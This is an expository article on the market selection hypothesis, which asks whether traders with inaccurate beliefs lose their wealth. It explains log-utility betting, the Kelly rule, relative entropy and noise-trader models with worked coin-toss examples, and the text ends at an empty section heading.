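# The market selection hypothesis: whether traders with inaccurate beliefs lose all their wealth

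## What the market selection hypothesis says and the terms needed to state it

The market selection hypothesis is the claim in economics that traders who act on inaccurate probabilities of future events keep losing wealth to traders who act on accurate ones. The inaccurate traders would eventually have almost no wealth, so their beliefs would no longer affect prices, and prices would reflect the beliefs of the accurate traders. This would happen even if most traders started out with inaccurate beliefs.

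A simple bet illustrates the idea. Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Ann knows this, while Bob thinks the coin is fair. They can trade a contract that pays one unit of money if the next toss is heads and nothing if it is tails. The contract is worth 0.60 to Ann and 0.50 to Bob, so Ann is glad to buy it from Bob at 0.55, and he is glad to sell. Each expects to gain 0.05, but only Ann is right. She makes 0.45 on heads and loses 0.55 on tails, for an average gain of 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.4 × 0.55 = 0.05. Bob wins 40 per cent of the tosses and may be ahead for some time. But if they trade one contract a toss for 1,000 tosses, Ann can expect to be about 50 units ahead, and Bob's chance of being ahead is under one in a thousand.

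Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025) give the general intuition in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*. When two traders disagree, the accurate one takes money from the other in the events that the accurate one considers likely, and those events do happen often.

The bet leaves out several features of real markets. Traders choose how much to stake, spend part of their wealth as they go, and may change their minds. The price also depends on who has the money. It is harder to tell whether the intuition still holds when these features are included, and economists relied on the argument for decades before anyone checked it formally.

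### From firms to investors

The market selection hypothesis began as an argument about firms. Economic theory assumed that firms maximise profit, and critics objected that managers lack both the information and the tools to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, replied that firms that realise profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever reasoning or luck produced the result. He imagined thousands of travellers who set out from Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has any petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an observer might well credit them with foresight even though they chose it by chance.

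Two of Alchian's cautions apply equally to traders. First, success is relative. "As in a race, the award goes to the relatively fastest", even if everybody is slow, so selection can only favour the best of those present. Second, success can come from luck. Alchian borrowed an example from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss loses the lead. After ten years, about a hundred pairs would still be playing. A long record of success is therefore weak evidence of skill unless one knows how many people started.

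Stephen Enke sharpened the claim in 1951, arguing that under strong competition the surviving firms will be close to true profit maximisers. Milton Friedman made it famous in 1953, writing that natural selection "helps to validate" the assumption of profit maximisation. Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*, recount this history along with Tjalling Koopmans's 1957 objection that if selection is the reason for believing in profit maximisation, economists should model the selection itself and examine what it implies.

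Writers on the stock market took up the argument in the 1960s. Paul Cootner stated more or less the modern hypothesis in *The Random Character of Stock Market Prices* (1964), where he wrote that if some group of traders consistently forecast better than average, "they would accumulate wealth and give their forecasts greater and greater weight". Fama (1965) only implied selection in *The Behavior of Stock-Market Prices*. He reasoned that traders who are good at estimating what a stock is worth will sell when its price rises too high, and so may burst bubbles before they get going. Fama thought that whether a market has enough such traders depends more on their resources than on their number, and that one well-informed and well-funded specialist per stock might be enough.

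Lawrence Blume and David Easley, the economists who have done most to test the argument mathematically, named the hypothesis and date their interest in it to 1981. They have been inconsistent about whether to credit it to Friedman. In *The Market Organism*, Blume and Easley (2006) call the usual attribution to him incorrect, but in *Market Competition and Selection* (2007) they list him with Fama and Cootner as a proponent of selection among investors. Friedman's much-quoted passage is about businesses rather than investors.

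Economists had a strong reason to want the hypothesis to be true. The standard theory of rational choice requires a trader to have probabilities and revise them consistently, but the probabilities need not be right. Blume and Easley point out that, on this assumption alone, almost any pattern of prices for simple bets is consistent with equilibrium. To get predictions, theorists usually add "rational expectations", the assumption that traders' beliefs are correct, which raises the question of how all those traders came to know the truth. Selection would let theorists assume only that some traders are right at the outset, because trade would then shift wealth to them. *The Market Selection Hypothesis* (Beker 2023) accordingly treats the hypothesis as a foundation of the efficient-markets hypothesis, the doctrine that asset prices already incorporate the available information.

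### Averaging, selecting and learning from prices

Selection is only one way in which a market price could turn out to be accurate. Blume and Easley distinguish it from two others.

A price can average the traders' beliefs. If the true probability is 0.6, and two equally rich traders believe 0.5 and 0.7, a price halfway between them is correct even though both traders are wrong. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, a 2026 paper on markets where people bet on elections, models the price as an average of beliefs weighted by the dollars each trader commits. In this model, the price is wrong if traders forecast from their own political leanings and the people with the most money at stake lean differently from the electorate. The traders' errors may not cancel under the initial distribution of money.

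Traders can also learn from prices what other traders know. Mailath and Sandroni (2000), in *Market Selection and Asymmetric Information*, explain why this differs from selection. Suppose one trader receives information that an event has probability 0.3 and another trader does not. While the informed trader is poor, their trades hardly affect the price, and the information stays private. Once they are rich, the price may reveal the information, so their advantage shrinks as their wealth grows. Suppose instead that the second trader believes the probability is 0.5 and sees no reason to defer to anyone. Then the accurate trader keeps the advantage even after becoming rich.

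Selection is that last case, in which people act on their disagreements and wealth moves as a result. Blume and Easley leave learning from others out of most of their work, partly to isolate the effect of wealth and partly because they expect people in developed financial markets to trade much faster than they learn from one another. In a small, slow market, such as the one for houses in Ithaca, New York, learning may be faster than trading.

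### The vocabulary

A *belief* here assigns a probability to every possible sequence of future events, and so it includes a rule for revising forecasts as events occur. The *prior* is its starting point. Suppose that Bob, instead of being sure the coin is fair, gives probability one half to "fair" and one half to "60 per cent heads". His forecast of heads on the first toss is then 0.55. If the coin lands heads, Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities on evidence, raises the probability of the 60 per cent coin from 0.500 to 0.545, and Bob's forecast for the next toss rises to about 0.5545. Blume and Easley prove that any rule for forecasting the next event from past ones corresponds to some belief, so saying that traders have beliefs does not assume that they are sensible.

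An *Arrow security*, named after the economist Kenneth Arrow, is a contract that pays one unit if a specified event happens and nothing otherwise. The contract that Ann bought from Bob is one. More complicated assets are bundles of Arrow securities. For example, a share that pays 3 after heads and 1 after tails pays the same as three heads contracts and one tails contract. If those contracts cost 0.55 and 0.45, the share should cost 2.10. At any other price, traders could make a riskless profit by buying the cheaper version and selling the more expensive one.

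In a *complete market*, traders can bet on every event, either directly or by combining assets. For a single coin toss, the share just described and a bond that pays 1 either way are enough, because buying half a share and selling half a bond pays 1 after heads and 0 after tails. In an *incomplete market*, some bets are missing or restricted. If Ann and Bob can trade only the bond, they cannot act on their disagreement, so Bob loses no wealth from his error.

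Traders also differ in how much they value future consumption. A trader's *discount factor* is the weight they give to the next period's utility relative to this period's, where utility is a number measuring how much they value an amount of consumption. With a discount factor of 0.95, utility ten periods away counts for about 60 per cent as much as utility now; with 0.90, it counts for about 35 per cent. A trader with a higher discount factor is more patient, meaning more willing to give up consumption today for consumption later. Patience can matter as much as accurate beliefs in determining whether a trader keeps their wealth.

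*Risk aversion* is the strength of a trader's dislike of gambles. It comes from the curvature of the utility function, which means that each extra unit of consumption adds less utility than the one before. *Logarithmic utility*, where utility is the logarithm of consumption, makes the arithmetic easiest. Someone with logarithmic utility would value a fair toss between consuming 50 and consuming 150 the same as consuming 86.6 for certain, although the toss gives 100 on average. Traders with logarithmic utility divide their savings among the possible events in proportion to the probabilities they believe, whatever the prices; in Easley and colleagues' phrase, they "bet" their beliefs. If Ann believes heads has a probability of 0.6 and has 100 units to invest, she puts 60 into heads contracts and 40 into tails contracts. She puts 60 into heads whether those contracts cost 0.50 each, which buys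 her 120, or 0.75 each, which buys her 80.

An allocation of consumption is *Pareto optimal* if nobody can be made better off, by their own beliefs, without making another worse off. If Ann and Bob each hold a safe income and do not bet, the allocation is not Pareto optimal, because a small bet at 0.55 would look like an improvement to both. The bet counts as an improvement for Bob because the definition uses his own beliefs, even though he is mistaken. Competitive trade in a complete market leads to Pareto optimal allocations, so a theorist can find out who survives by studying those allocations directly. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) proves its theorem on complete markets this way.

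A trader *vanishes* if the trader's consumption tends to zero over time, and *survives* otherwise. A trader whose consumption keeps halving (8, 4, 2, 1, and so on) vanishes, even though consumption never reaches exactly zero. A trader whose consumption repeatedly falls close to zero but always returns to 5 later survives. Easley and colleagues, whose traders reinvest everything, instead use *wealth share*, a trader's fraction of all traders' wealth. Theorists usually prove that a trader vanishes or survives "with probability one", because an extremely unlikely run of tosses could in principle let any trader survive.

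It remains to say what "accurate" means. The measure that turns out to govern the movement of wealth is *relative entropy*, also known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Write p_s for the true probability of event s and b_s for the probability that the trader assigns to it. The relative entropy of the belief is

D(p, b) = Σ_s p_s log(p_s / b_s),

where the sum runs over all the possible events and the logarithm is the natural one. For Bob, who believes 0.5 when the truth is 0.6, it is

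0.6 × log(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × log(0.4/0.5) = 0.1094 − 0.0893 ≈ 0.020.

This figure is zero only for a correct belief, such as Ann's. Bob's figure is the average log-likelihood that his belief loses per toss, and though small, it accumulates. After 100 tosses the loss averages about 2, so the record of tosses is typically seven or eight times as probable under Ann's belief as under Bob's. After 1,000 tosses it is typically over 500 million times as probable.

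Relative entropy depends on more than the distance between a belief and the true probability. A trader who believes 0.7 misses the truth by 0.1, just as Bob does, but has a relative entropy of 0.0226, so Bob is slightly more accurate by this measure. In the market where beliefs of 0.5 and 0.7 averaged out to a correct price, selection therefore favours the trader who believes 0.5 if both traders have logarithmic utility and are equally patient, and the price moves away from the truth over time. A belief that gives zero probability to something that can happen has infinite relative entropy, and Easley and colleagues note that a trader who keeps staking nothing on a possible event is bound to vanish.

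According to Blume and Easley's *Heterogeneity, Selection, and Wealth Dynamics* (2010), the hypothesis holds when markets are complete, traders share the same discount factor, and the aggregate endowment (the total amount available for consumption in a period) stays within bounds. It can fail when inaccurate traders are more patient than accurate ones, when the economy grows too quickly, when some bets are unavailable, or when traders have certain attitudes to saving and risk.

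## How repeated bets move wealth in a market of traders with logarithmic utility

The clearest case of selection is an example in several papers by Blume and Easley. In each period a coin lands heads or tails, and the chance of heads never changes. Traders can buy an Arrow security on either outcome. They all have logarithmic utility and the same discount factor, β, and each holds a fixed belief about the chance of heads. The aggregate endowment is constant, so the toss affects only how it is divided among the traders. Suppose Ann believes the chance of heads is 0.6 and Bob believes it is 0.5. Each represents a large group of identical people, because the model assumes that nobody considers how their own trades affect the price.

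### What each trader buys

A trader with wealth w decides how much to save and how to divide the savings between heads and tails contracts. With logarithmic utility, neither decision depends on prices. The logarithm turns multiplication into addition, so if savings buy half as much as before, the utility of future consumption falls by the same amount however much the trader saves. The trader therefore has no reason to save more or less. In each period, the trader consumes the fraction 1 − β of wealth, which is 5 per cent if β is 0.95, and saves the rest.

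To divide the savings, the trader needs prices. One heads contract and one tails contract together pay 1 for certain, and QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets*, an online lecture with computer code, derives that such a riskless payment always costs β in this economy. Write the two prices as βq and β(1 − q), so that q is the price of heads as a fraction of the cost of the pair. The trader has βw to spend, and the β cancels. Someone who puts the fraction a of their savings into heads will have aw/q after heads and (1 − a)w/(1 − q) after tails. If they believe that heads has probability b, the expected logarithm of their wealth is

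b log(aw/q) + (1 − b) log((1 − a)w/(1 − q)).

In this expression, only the terms b log a + (1 − b) log(1 − a) depend on a. Their sum is largest when b/a = (1 − b)/(1 − a), which means a = b. So traders with logarithmic utility put a share of their savings into heads equal to the probability they assign to heads, whatever the price. Ann puts in 60 per cent of her savings and Bob puts in 50 per cent of his.

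### The price as a wealth-weighted average of beliefs

Because the aggregate endowment is the same after heads as after tails, the traders together must hold equal numbers of the two contracts. The prices are then proportional to the amounts of money that traders spend on each. A trader with wealth share r and belief b supplies r × b of all the money, as heads spending. Adding up over traders gives

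q = r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …,

the average of the traders' beliefs, weighted by their wealth. If Ann and Bob are equally rich, the price is 0.55.

Blume and Easley assume the constant endowment partly so that a "correct" price has a clear meaning. If there were more to consume after heads than after tails, people would value an extra unit after heads less, and the heads contract would cost less than the probability of heads even if everyone knew that probability.

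*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) derives the same price for traders who follow the Kelly rule, a gambling rule that John Kelly published in 1956 and that amounts to maximising the expected logarithm of wealth. A Kelly bettor whose belief b is above the price q stakes the fraction (b − q)/(1 − q) of their wealth on the event and keeps the rest in cash. At a price of 0.55, Ann stakes 11.1 per cent of her wealth on heads. If she has 100 units, she ends with 109.1 after heads and 88.9 after tails, the same as if she had put 60 into heads and 40 into tails. The two strategies are equivalent because a heads contract and a tails contract together are as good as cash. The winners' gains equal the losers' losses after either outcome only when the price is the wealth-weighted average belief.

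### How each toss moves wealth

Suppose a trader with wealth share r gives heads probability b, and the market price implies probability q. After heads, the trader's share becomes r × b/q. After tails, it becomes r × (1 − b)/(1 − q). A trader's wealth share therefore grows whenever they gave the actual outcome a higher probability than the price implied.

When the traders start with equal wealth and the price is 0.55, heads raises Ann's share of wealth from 0.500 to 0.545, and tails lowers it to 0.444. She loses more on tails than she gains on heads, but heads comes up more often, so her share rises to 0.505 on average. The price moves to 0.5545 after heads and 0.5444 after tails, because the winner now has more weight in the average of beliefs that sets the price.

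We can track the ratio of two traders' wealth without following the price, because both traders face the same q and it cancels when one share is divided by the other. Ann's wealth relative to Bob's is multiplied by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 after every head and by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 after every tail. Easley and colleagues show that, for any number of events, each round multiplies the wealth ratio by the ratio of the fractions that the two traders had invested in the event that occurred.

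After n tosses with H heads, in any order, Ann has 1.2^H × 0.8^(n − H) times as much wealth as Bob. The table gives this ratio when H equals its expected value, along with the chance that Bob is ahead.

| Tosses | Heads | Ann's wealth share | Price of heads | Chance that Bob is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.550 | (equal) |
| 10 | 6 | 55% | 0.555 | 37% |
| 100 | 60 | 88% | 0.588 | 18% |
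| 1,000 | 600 | above 99.9999% | 0.600 | under 0.1% |

After 100 tosses, Ann typically has 7.5 times as much wealth as Bob. But Bob is ahead if 55 or fewer tosses were heads, which happens 17.9 per cent of the time. With 50 heads he would have 88 per cent of the wealth, and the probability of 50 or fewer heads is 2.7 per cent.

If Ann and Bob began with a million dollars each, Bob would typically have less than half a cent after 1,000 tosses. Even in an unlucky run for Ann, with only 570 heads, she would have nearly 2,900 times as much as Bob. The logarithm of the ratio of Ann's wealth to Bob's grows on average by 0.020 per toss, which is Bob's relative entropy, while the typical size of the random deviation grows only with the square root of the number of tosses. When neither trader is exactly right, the average growth per toss is Bob's relative entropy minus Ann's.

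### Wealth shares as Bayesian probabilities

The figures after the first head, 0.545 and 0.5545, are the same ones Bayes' rule gave for the Bob who was unsure which of two coins he faced.

The match is exact after every toss. Suppose somebody who does not trade has a list of hypotheses, one for each trader's belief, and gives hypothesis i the probability rᵢ. After heads, Bayes' rule changes that probability to

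rᵢbᵢ / (r₁b₁ + r₂b₂ + …).

The denominator is the forecaster's probability of heads before the toss, which is also the market price q, so the expression equals trader i's new wealth share. Wealth shares therefore change exactly as this forecaster's probabilities do, and the price always equals the forecaster's probability of heads. Blume and Easley write that "the market is a Bayesian learner", although no trader has to use Bayes' rule. Massari (2020), in *Price Probabilities*, credits the result to both Mark Rubinstein's 1974 work and Blume and Easley.

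The forecaster's prior corresponds to the initial distribution of wealth, and there is no reason for that distribution to favour plausible beliefs. The beliefs themselves can influence it. QuantEcon gives an example with two traders whose uncertain incomes always add up to 1. The first trader expects to receive 0.50 on average, but the second expects the first to receive 0.71. This makes claims on the first trader's income expensive, so the first trader starts with 59 per cent of the wealth. The prior on the first trader's belief would then be 0.59 because of what the second trader expects.

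Beygelzimer and colleagues note that Bayesian updating makes the best use of past outcomes if the truth was drawn from the prior, but that the initial distribution of wealth, which serves as the prior here, is unlikely to meet this condition. They therefore also prove a guarantee that requires no assumption about where the outcomes come from.

### How far the price can fall behind the best trader

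Score each forecast by its *log loss*, the logarithm of 1 divided by the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. A forecast of 0.6 loses 0.51 if heads comes up and 0.92 if it does not. Let L be the total log loss of the market price over all rounds and Lᵢ the total log loss of trader i. Multiplying together all the changes in trader i's wealth gives

final share = initial share × e^(L − Lᵢ).

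Because no trader's share can exceed 1, L is at most Lᵢ + log(1/initial share) for every trader, including the one that turns out to be best.

The proof does not use a true probability, so the bound applies even if an adversary picks the outcomes to make the price forecast badly. It also applies if traders change their forecasts from round to round. If Ann starts with half the wealth, the price's total loss can exceed hers by at most 0.69, however many tosses there are. With 60 heads in 100 tosses, the price loses 0.57 more than she does, while Bob loses 2.01 more. In a market of 100 equally rich traders, the gap can be at most 4.6. The guarantee is weaker when the best forecaster starts out poor. For someone who begins with a millionth of the wealth, the gap can be as large as 13.8, because the price hardly reflects their belief until they have won many bets.

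Easley and colleagues measure each trader's *regret*, the total shortfall in log wealth against the best fixed division of savings chosen with hindsight. The logarithm of a trader's wealth relative to a rival's equals the rival's regret minus the trader's, plus a constant for initial wealth. A trader therefore survives only if their regret never exceeds any rival's by more than a fixed amount. This is stricter than the usual standard in computer science, which counts a learning method as successful if its regret per round tends to zero. Suppose a trader's regret exceeds a rival's by the logarithm of the number of rounds. The excess per round tends to zero, but after 1,000 rounds the trader's wealth relative to the rival's is a thousandth of what it was, and it keeps shrinking.

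### The best trader sets the limit

When one trader is more accurate than all the others, that trader's wealth share tends to 1 and the price tends to that trader's belief. The price is therefore correct in the long run only if that belief is correct. Blume and Easley point out that in this example selection cannot make the market more accurate than its best-informed trader.

It can even make the price worse, as in the earlier case of traders who believe 0.5 and 0.7. Kets, Pennock and colleagues, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*, simulate a starker case, with two Kelly bettors who believe 0.3 and 0.8 when the truth is 0.6. If the two are equally rich, the price is 0.55, which is off by 0.05. The trader who believes 0.8 has the lower relative entropy, so that trader takes all the wealth and the price goes to 0.8, which is off by 0.2. Averaging over people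 with different errors often works well. Beygelzimer and colleagues cite an online forecasting contest, ProbabilitySports, in which the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7 per cent of the participants. A market that ends up with one trader's belief has lost the benefit of averaging. (If several traders are equally accurate, none of them takes everything, and the price keeps fluctuating.)

Because only relative accuracy matters, the same belief can win in one market and lose in another. In one of QuantEcon's simulations, the share of a trader with a relative entropy of 0.108 goes to 1 against a rival at 0.241 but drifts towards 0 against a rival at 0.082.

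### Prices that learn while traders do not

Beygelzimer and colleagues also simulated 100 equally rich Kelly bettors with beliefs scattered at random between 0 and 1, betting on an event with a true probability of 0.5. In the run they report, the event happened in 10 of the first 15 rounds. The richest traders then were those with beliefs near two thirds, and a plot of wealth against belief almost perfectly matched the probability curve of a Bayesian who started with no opinion and saw the same 15 outcomes. Over 150 rounds, the price stayed very close to the fraction of rounds in which the event had happened so far. No trader ever changed their belief, so the price moved only because wealth shifted between traders.

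An accurate price does not show that traders have come to agree. After 1,000 tosses, Bob still thinks the coin is fair, and he still bets against Ann with whatever he has left. If he then inherited as much as Ann owns, the price would fall from 0.60 back to 0.55, as though the tosses had never happened, whereas a Bayesian forecaster would still take the tosses into account. The market's only record of past tosses is the distribution of wealth, so anything other than the bets that redistributes wealth, such as inheritance, taxes or new traders arriving, alters that record.

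### Which results need logarithmic utility

The rule for wealth ratios applies to any two traders with logarithmic utility and the same discount factor. The price cancels out of the ratio, whatever the other traders do. In simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues where only some agents were Kelly bettors, wealth still moved among those bettors according to Bayes' rule.

The exact match between the price and a Bayesian forecast depends on logarithmic utility. Massari studies traders with *constant relative risk aversion*, a family of utility functions in which γ measures the dislike of gambles and γ = 1 gives the logarithm. After heads, the ratio of Ann's consumption to Bob's is multiplied by 1.2^(1/γ). With γ = 2, this is as if a Bayesian counted each past toss as half a toss, and after 60 heads in 100 tosses Ann consumes 2.7 times as much as Bob instead of 7.5 times. With γ = 1/2, each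 toss counts double and she consumes 56 times as much. Ann gains on Bob in all three cases. More generally, in complete markets with a bounded aggregate endowment, risk aversion does not affect who survives.

The price is also no longer an average of beliefs. Suppose there are three possible events and two traders with γ = 2 and equal consumption. One trader gives the events probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the other gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both give the third event a probability of 0.1, but its price under Massari's formula is 0.12, again measured against the cost of a certain payment. The traders' disagreement lowers the prices of the first two events, which raises the relative price of the third. Beygelzimer and colleagues note that under constant absolute risk aversion, another common family of utility functions, the price is a weighted geometric average of beliefs.

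Blume and Easley's traders plan their consumption over an unlimited future, while Kets and colleagues' traders consume nothing and look only one round ahead. With logarithmic utility, both kinds divide their money in the same way, so the same trader wins. With other attitudes to risk, the two kinds divide their money differently, and inaccurate traders who look one round ahead can survive if they are cautious enough.

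Kets and colleagues show this with *fractional Kelly* bettors, who stake only a fixed fraction of what the Kelly rule recommends, as gamblers often do to reduce their risk. Beygelzimer and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to full Kelly betting on a compromise between one's own belief and the price. Someone who stakes a fifth of the Kelly amount, for example, bets as if their belief were four fifths of the way from their actual belief to the price. When the traders who believe 0.3 and 0.8 both stake one hundredth of the Kelly amount, both survive in the simulations, and the price averages about 0.6, the true probability. Kets and colleagues conjecture that as the stakes become very small, the traders' expected wealth shares approach 40 and 60 per cent, which would make the average belief, weighted by wealth, correct.

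The size of the stakes explains the difference. Suppose the trader who believes 0.8 has become rich and the price is close to 0.8. A tails contract then costs 0.2 but is worth 0.4, so the other trader's bet on tails has a positive expected profit. Under the Kelly rule, that trader stakes 62.5 per cent of their wealth, since they believe that tails has a probability of 0.7, and they lose the stake in six rounds out of ten. The wins do not make up for losses of that size, and their wealth shrinks by about 8 per cent in a typical round. With a stake of 0.6 per cent, the wins more than cover the losses, so the trader's wealth recovers and the price comes back down towards 0.6.

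## High returns and fast growth are different: noise traders and the Kelly rule

Both traders who staked a hundredth of the Kelly amount survived because they bet so little, not because they forecast well. Stake size matters because a bet can have a high average return and still ruin almost everyone who keeps making it.

Suppose heads still comes up 60 per cent of the time, but heads and tails contracts each cost 0.50, however many people buy. Ann puts 60 per cent of her wealth into heads and 40 per cent into tails every round, so she gains 20 per cent after heads and loses 20 per cent after tails. Carl puts 90 per cent into heads and 10 per cent into tails, so he gains 80 per cent after heads and loses 80 per cent after tails. Each starts with 100 units and reinvests everything.

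| | Ann (60/40) | Carl (90/10) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected return per round | 4% | 16% |
| Average change in log wealth per round | +0.020 | −0.291 |
| Wealth after 10 rounds with 6 heads | 122 | 5.4 |
| Wealth after 100 rounds with 60 heads | 749 | under a billionth |
| Expected wealth after 100 rounds | 5,050 | 279 million |

Carl's expected return is four times Ann's, yet he typically loses about a quarter of his wealth per round because he needs three heads to recover from one tail, and heads comes up only one and a half times as often as tails. He needs 74 heads to break even over 100 rounds, and the chance of that is about one in 400. His expected wealth of 279 million comes almost entirely from runs with around 93 heads, which have a chance of less than one in a trillion.

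A trader's wealth is multiplied by some factor each round, so the changes in its logarithm add up, and the law of large numbers applies to the sum. After many rounds, the average change in log wealth determines who is rich. At fixed prices, that average equals the relative entropy of the price minus the relative entropy of the trader's split. The relative entropy is 0.020 for the price of 0.50 and 0.311 for Carl's split, so his log wealth falls by an average of 0.291 a round.

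Carl's 90/10 split could come from a wrong belief or from a high tolerance for risk. He would choose it if he had logarithmic utility and believed that heads had a probability of 0.9. He would also choose it if he knew the true probability, looked one round ahead and had a relative risk aversion γ of about 0.18, far below the 1 of logarithmic utility.

### The Kelly rule

Ann is following the Kelly rule. Because her probabilities are correct, no other split would make the logarithm of her wealth grow faster on average.

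Leo Breiman analysed the Kelly rule in *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), using the example of a gambler whose infinitely rich friend will match any bet on a coin biased towards heads. A gambler who stakes everything on heads each time will almost certainly go bankrupt. Under the Kelly rule, the gambler stakes a fraction of wealth equal to the probability of heads minus the probability of tails, which is 20 per cent for our coin. Ann's 60/40 split has the same effect, because her 80 tails contracts and 80 of her 120 heads contracts together pay 80 units whichever side comes up, which leaves 20 of her 100 units at stake. If the gambler stakes more than a critical fraction, about 39 per cent here, the gambler's fortune tends to zero even though every bet is favourable. Carl's split exceeds this fraction, since it amounts to staking 80 per cent.

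Breiman proved that no other strategy beats the Kelly rule in the long run. The ratio of any other strategy's fortune to the Kelly fortune converges to a finite limit whose expected value is at most 1. The ratio tends to zero unless the other strategy becomes close to the Kelly rule over time. Under a technical condition on the odds, the Kelly rule also takes no more rounds on average than any other strategy to reach a target sum, as that sum grows large.

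The Kelly rule is not the right choice for everybody. A gambler who wants the best chance of reaching a set sum within ten tosses should choose different stakes, which Breiman worked out. Somebody who cares only about expected wealth should stake everything. If Carl knows the truth and has a low γ, he prefers 90/10, even though he will end up poor.

### Noise traders who profit from the risk they create

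A *noise trader* acts on beliefs that are not grounded in information about the asset. Friedman had argued that noise traders lose money to better-informed speculators and so cannot affect prices for long. *Noise Trader Risk in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1989; published in the *Journal of Political Economy* in 1990) challenged the claim that they lose money by showing that they can earn higher average returns than rational investors.

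In their model, people live for two periods, invest when young, and sell and consume when old. Two assets pay the same certain dividend r. Anyone can turn the safe asset into consumption and back, so its price is always 1. The other asset comes in a fixed quantity of one unit per person, and its owners can only sell it to the next generation. If everybody were rational, it would cost 1 too. But a share n of each generation are noise traders, who misjudge next period's price by an amount x. This error is the same for all of them, varies randomly between generations, and has mean m and variance σ². The price is then

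1 + n(x − m)/(1 + r) + nm/r − nk/r,

where k = 2gnσ²/(1 + r)² and g measures risk aversion.

The second term is the effect of the current generation's swing in mood, and the third is the effect of noise traders' average optimism. The last term is negative because a rational investor who buys the asset cheaply may have to sell when the next generation is even more pessimistic. This risk exists only because noise traders are unpredictable, but it makes rational investors demand a discount and stops them from betting heavily against noise traders.

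The average gap between a noise trader's return and a rational investor's is

m − (m² + σ²)/k.

The first term is the reward for holding more of the discounted asset. The other terms are losses, because optimism raises the price (the m² term) and noise traders tend to buy when other noise traders have pushed the price up (the σ² term). A large k shrinks both losses, because it means rational investors are too wary to exploit the errors.

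If n = 0.5, r = 0.05, σ = 0.01 and k = 0.025, and noise traders overestimate the price by m = 0.01 on average, the asset has an average price of 0.85, although it pays the same dividends as one that costs 1. On average, a noise trader holds 1.4 units, a rational investor holds 0.6, and the noise trader earns 0.002 more per period. With the other values unchanged, noise traders stay ahead if m is between 0.005 and 0.02, and fall behind if it is lower or higher. These numbers require extremely risk-averse traders, but if the dividend is also uncertain, rational investors have another reason to hold back, and noise traders stay ahead over a wider range of m.

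Even when the noise traders earn higher returns, their expected utility under the true probabilities is lower than the rational investors', because they bear too much risk. De Long and colleagues acknowledge that noise traders might also be "poor virtually for certain", as Carl is, even if their expected wealth is high. The model cannot show whether this happens, because nobody in it lives long enough to accumulate wealth.

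De Long and colleagues instead let new investors choose whom to copy. If they copy the group that earned the higher return, noise traders can persist and may even take over, but noise traders dwindle to almost nothing if new investors copy the group with the higher utility, which accounts for risk. Hirshleifer and Luo, in *On the survival of overconfident traders in a competitive securities market*, similarly assume that strategies spread according to their recent profits, and find that overconfident traders always remain a substantial part of the population. In both models, strategies spread because people copy them, whereas the market selection hypothesis concerns the wealth of people who stick to their beliefs.

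### Overconfident traders as a group

*The Survival of Noise Traders in Financial Markets* (De Long, Shleifer and colleagues, 1991) models noise traders who do not affect prices, which are set outside the model. Returns contain a shock common to all assets and a shock specific to each asset. Noise traders underestimate the variance of the asset-specific shock, so they take too much risk and earn a higher expected return than rational investors. With probability close to one, they eventually hold a high share of all wealth, even though they also consume more.

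The claim is about noise traders as a group. Any one of them will probably do badly, but they face different individual shocks, so a few will be lucky, and their gains are supposed to keep the group's share of wealth rising. Blume and Easley call this argument "an instructive misuse of the strong law of large numbers".

They show the problem in a simpler model with no common shock. Each trader has their own coin, bets on it in every round and receives 2 for each unit staked on the winning side. Half of the traders know the probability of heads, and the other half hold a more extreme belief. The traders are otherwise identical, with the same risk aversion γ. The ratio of any informed trader's wealth to any noise trader's wealth then tends to infinity, and the logarithm of this ratio grows per round by the noise trader's relative entropy divided by γ.

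Which group ends up with the wealth depends on whether the number of traders or the length of time goes to infinity first. If each group is infinitely large, averaging over infinitely many coins removes all luck. Each group's wealth then grows at exactly its expected return, and noise traders, whose expected return is higher, end up with everything. If each group has finitely many members, however large the number, every noise trader eventually falls behind every informed trader, so the group does too. Blume and Easley argue that only the second calculation is relevant, because real economies have finitely many people.

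Suppose a million people split their money 60/40 like Ann and another million split theirs 90/10 like Carl, with each person betting on their own coin. After 100 rounds, Carl's group is almost certainly richer, because a handful of its members have seen 80 or more heads. After 1,000 rounds, the chance that even one of them has as much money as they started with is below one in a billion, and Ann's group holds almost all the wealth. Blume and Easley are right about the eventual outcome, but a large group of reckless traders can stay ahead for a while. The number of people needed to keep the group ahead grows exponentially with the number of rounds.

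Blume and Easley's other objection is more damaging to the 1991 result. They point out that because prices in the model are fixed, the traders are not really trading with each other. If mistaken traders came to own most of the market, prices would reflect their mistakes, and accurate traders might be able to profit from them.

Suppose Dina knows that the chance of heads is 0.6 and Ed believes it is 0.69. Both have γ = 2, which makes them more cautious than a Kelly bettor, and both look one round ahead and reinvest everything. When each contract costs 0.50, Dina splits her wealth 55/45 between heads and tails, and Ed splits his 60/40. Ed's overconfidence offsets his caution, so he happens to choose the Kelly split. His log wealth grows by 0.020 a round against Dina's 0.015, so he pulls ahead in the long run, even if there are no other noise traders.

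Overconfidence paid off only while the price did not respond to it. Suppose instead that Dina and Ed set the price between them. If Ed became rich, heads would cost almost 0.69. At that price Dina would put only 65 per cent of her wealth into heads, and her wealth would grow by about 1.4 per cent a round at Ed's expense. The price lies between their two splits however wealth is divided, and Dina's split is closer to the truth. Ed's wealth therefore shrinks relative to Dina's over time, and Dina ends up with everything.

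This objection does not apply to the 1990 result, because its noise traders do move prices. Mistaken traders can distort prices and earn high average returns, provided there is a steady supply of them. Neither paper shows that they keep their wealth when they trade against accurate traders indefinitely. Blume and Easley think a simpler argument for the survival of mistaken traders is that accurate traders may lack the contracts they would need to bet against them.

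### Selection among investment rules

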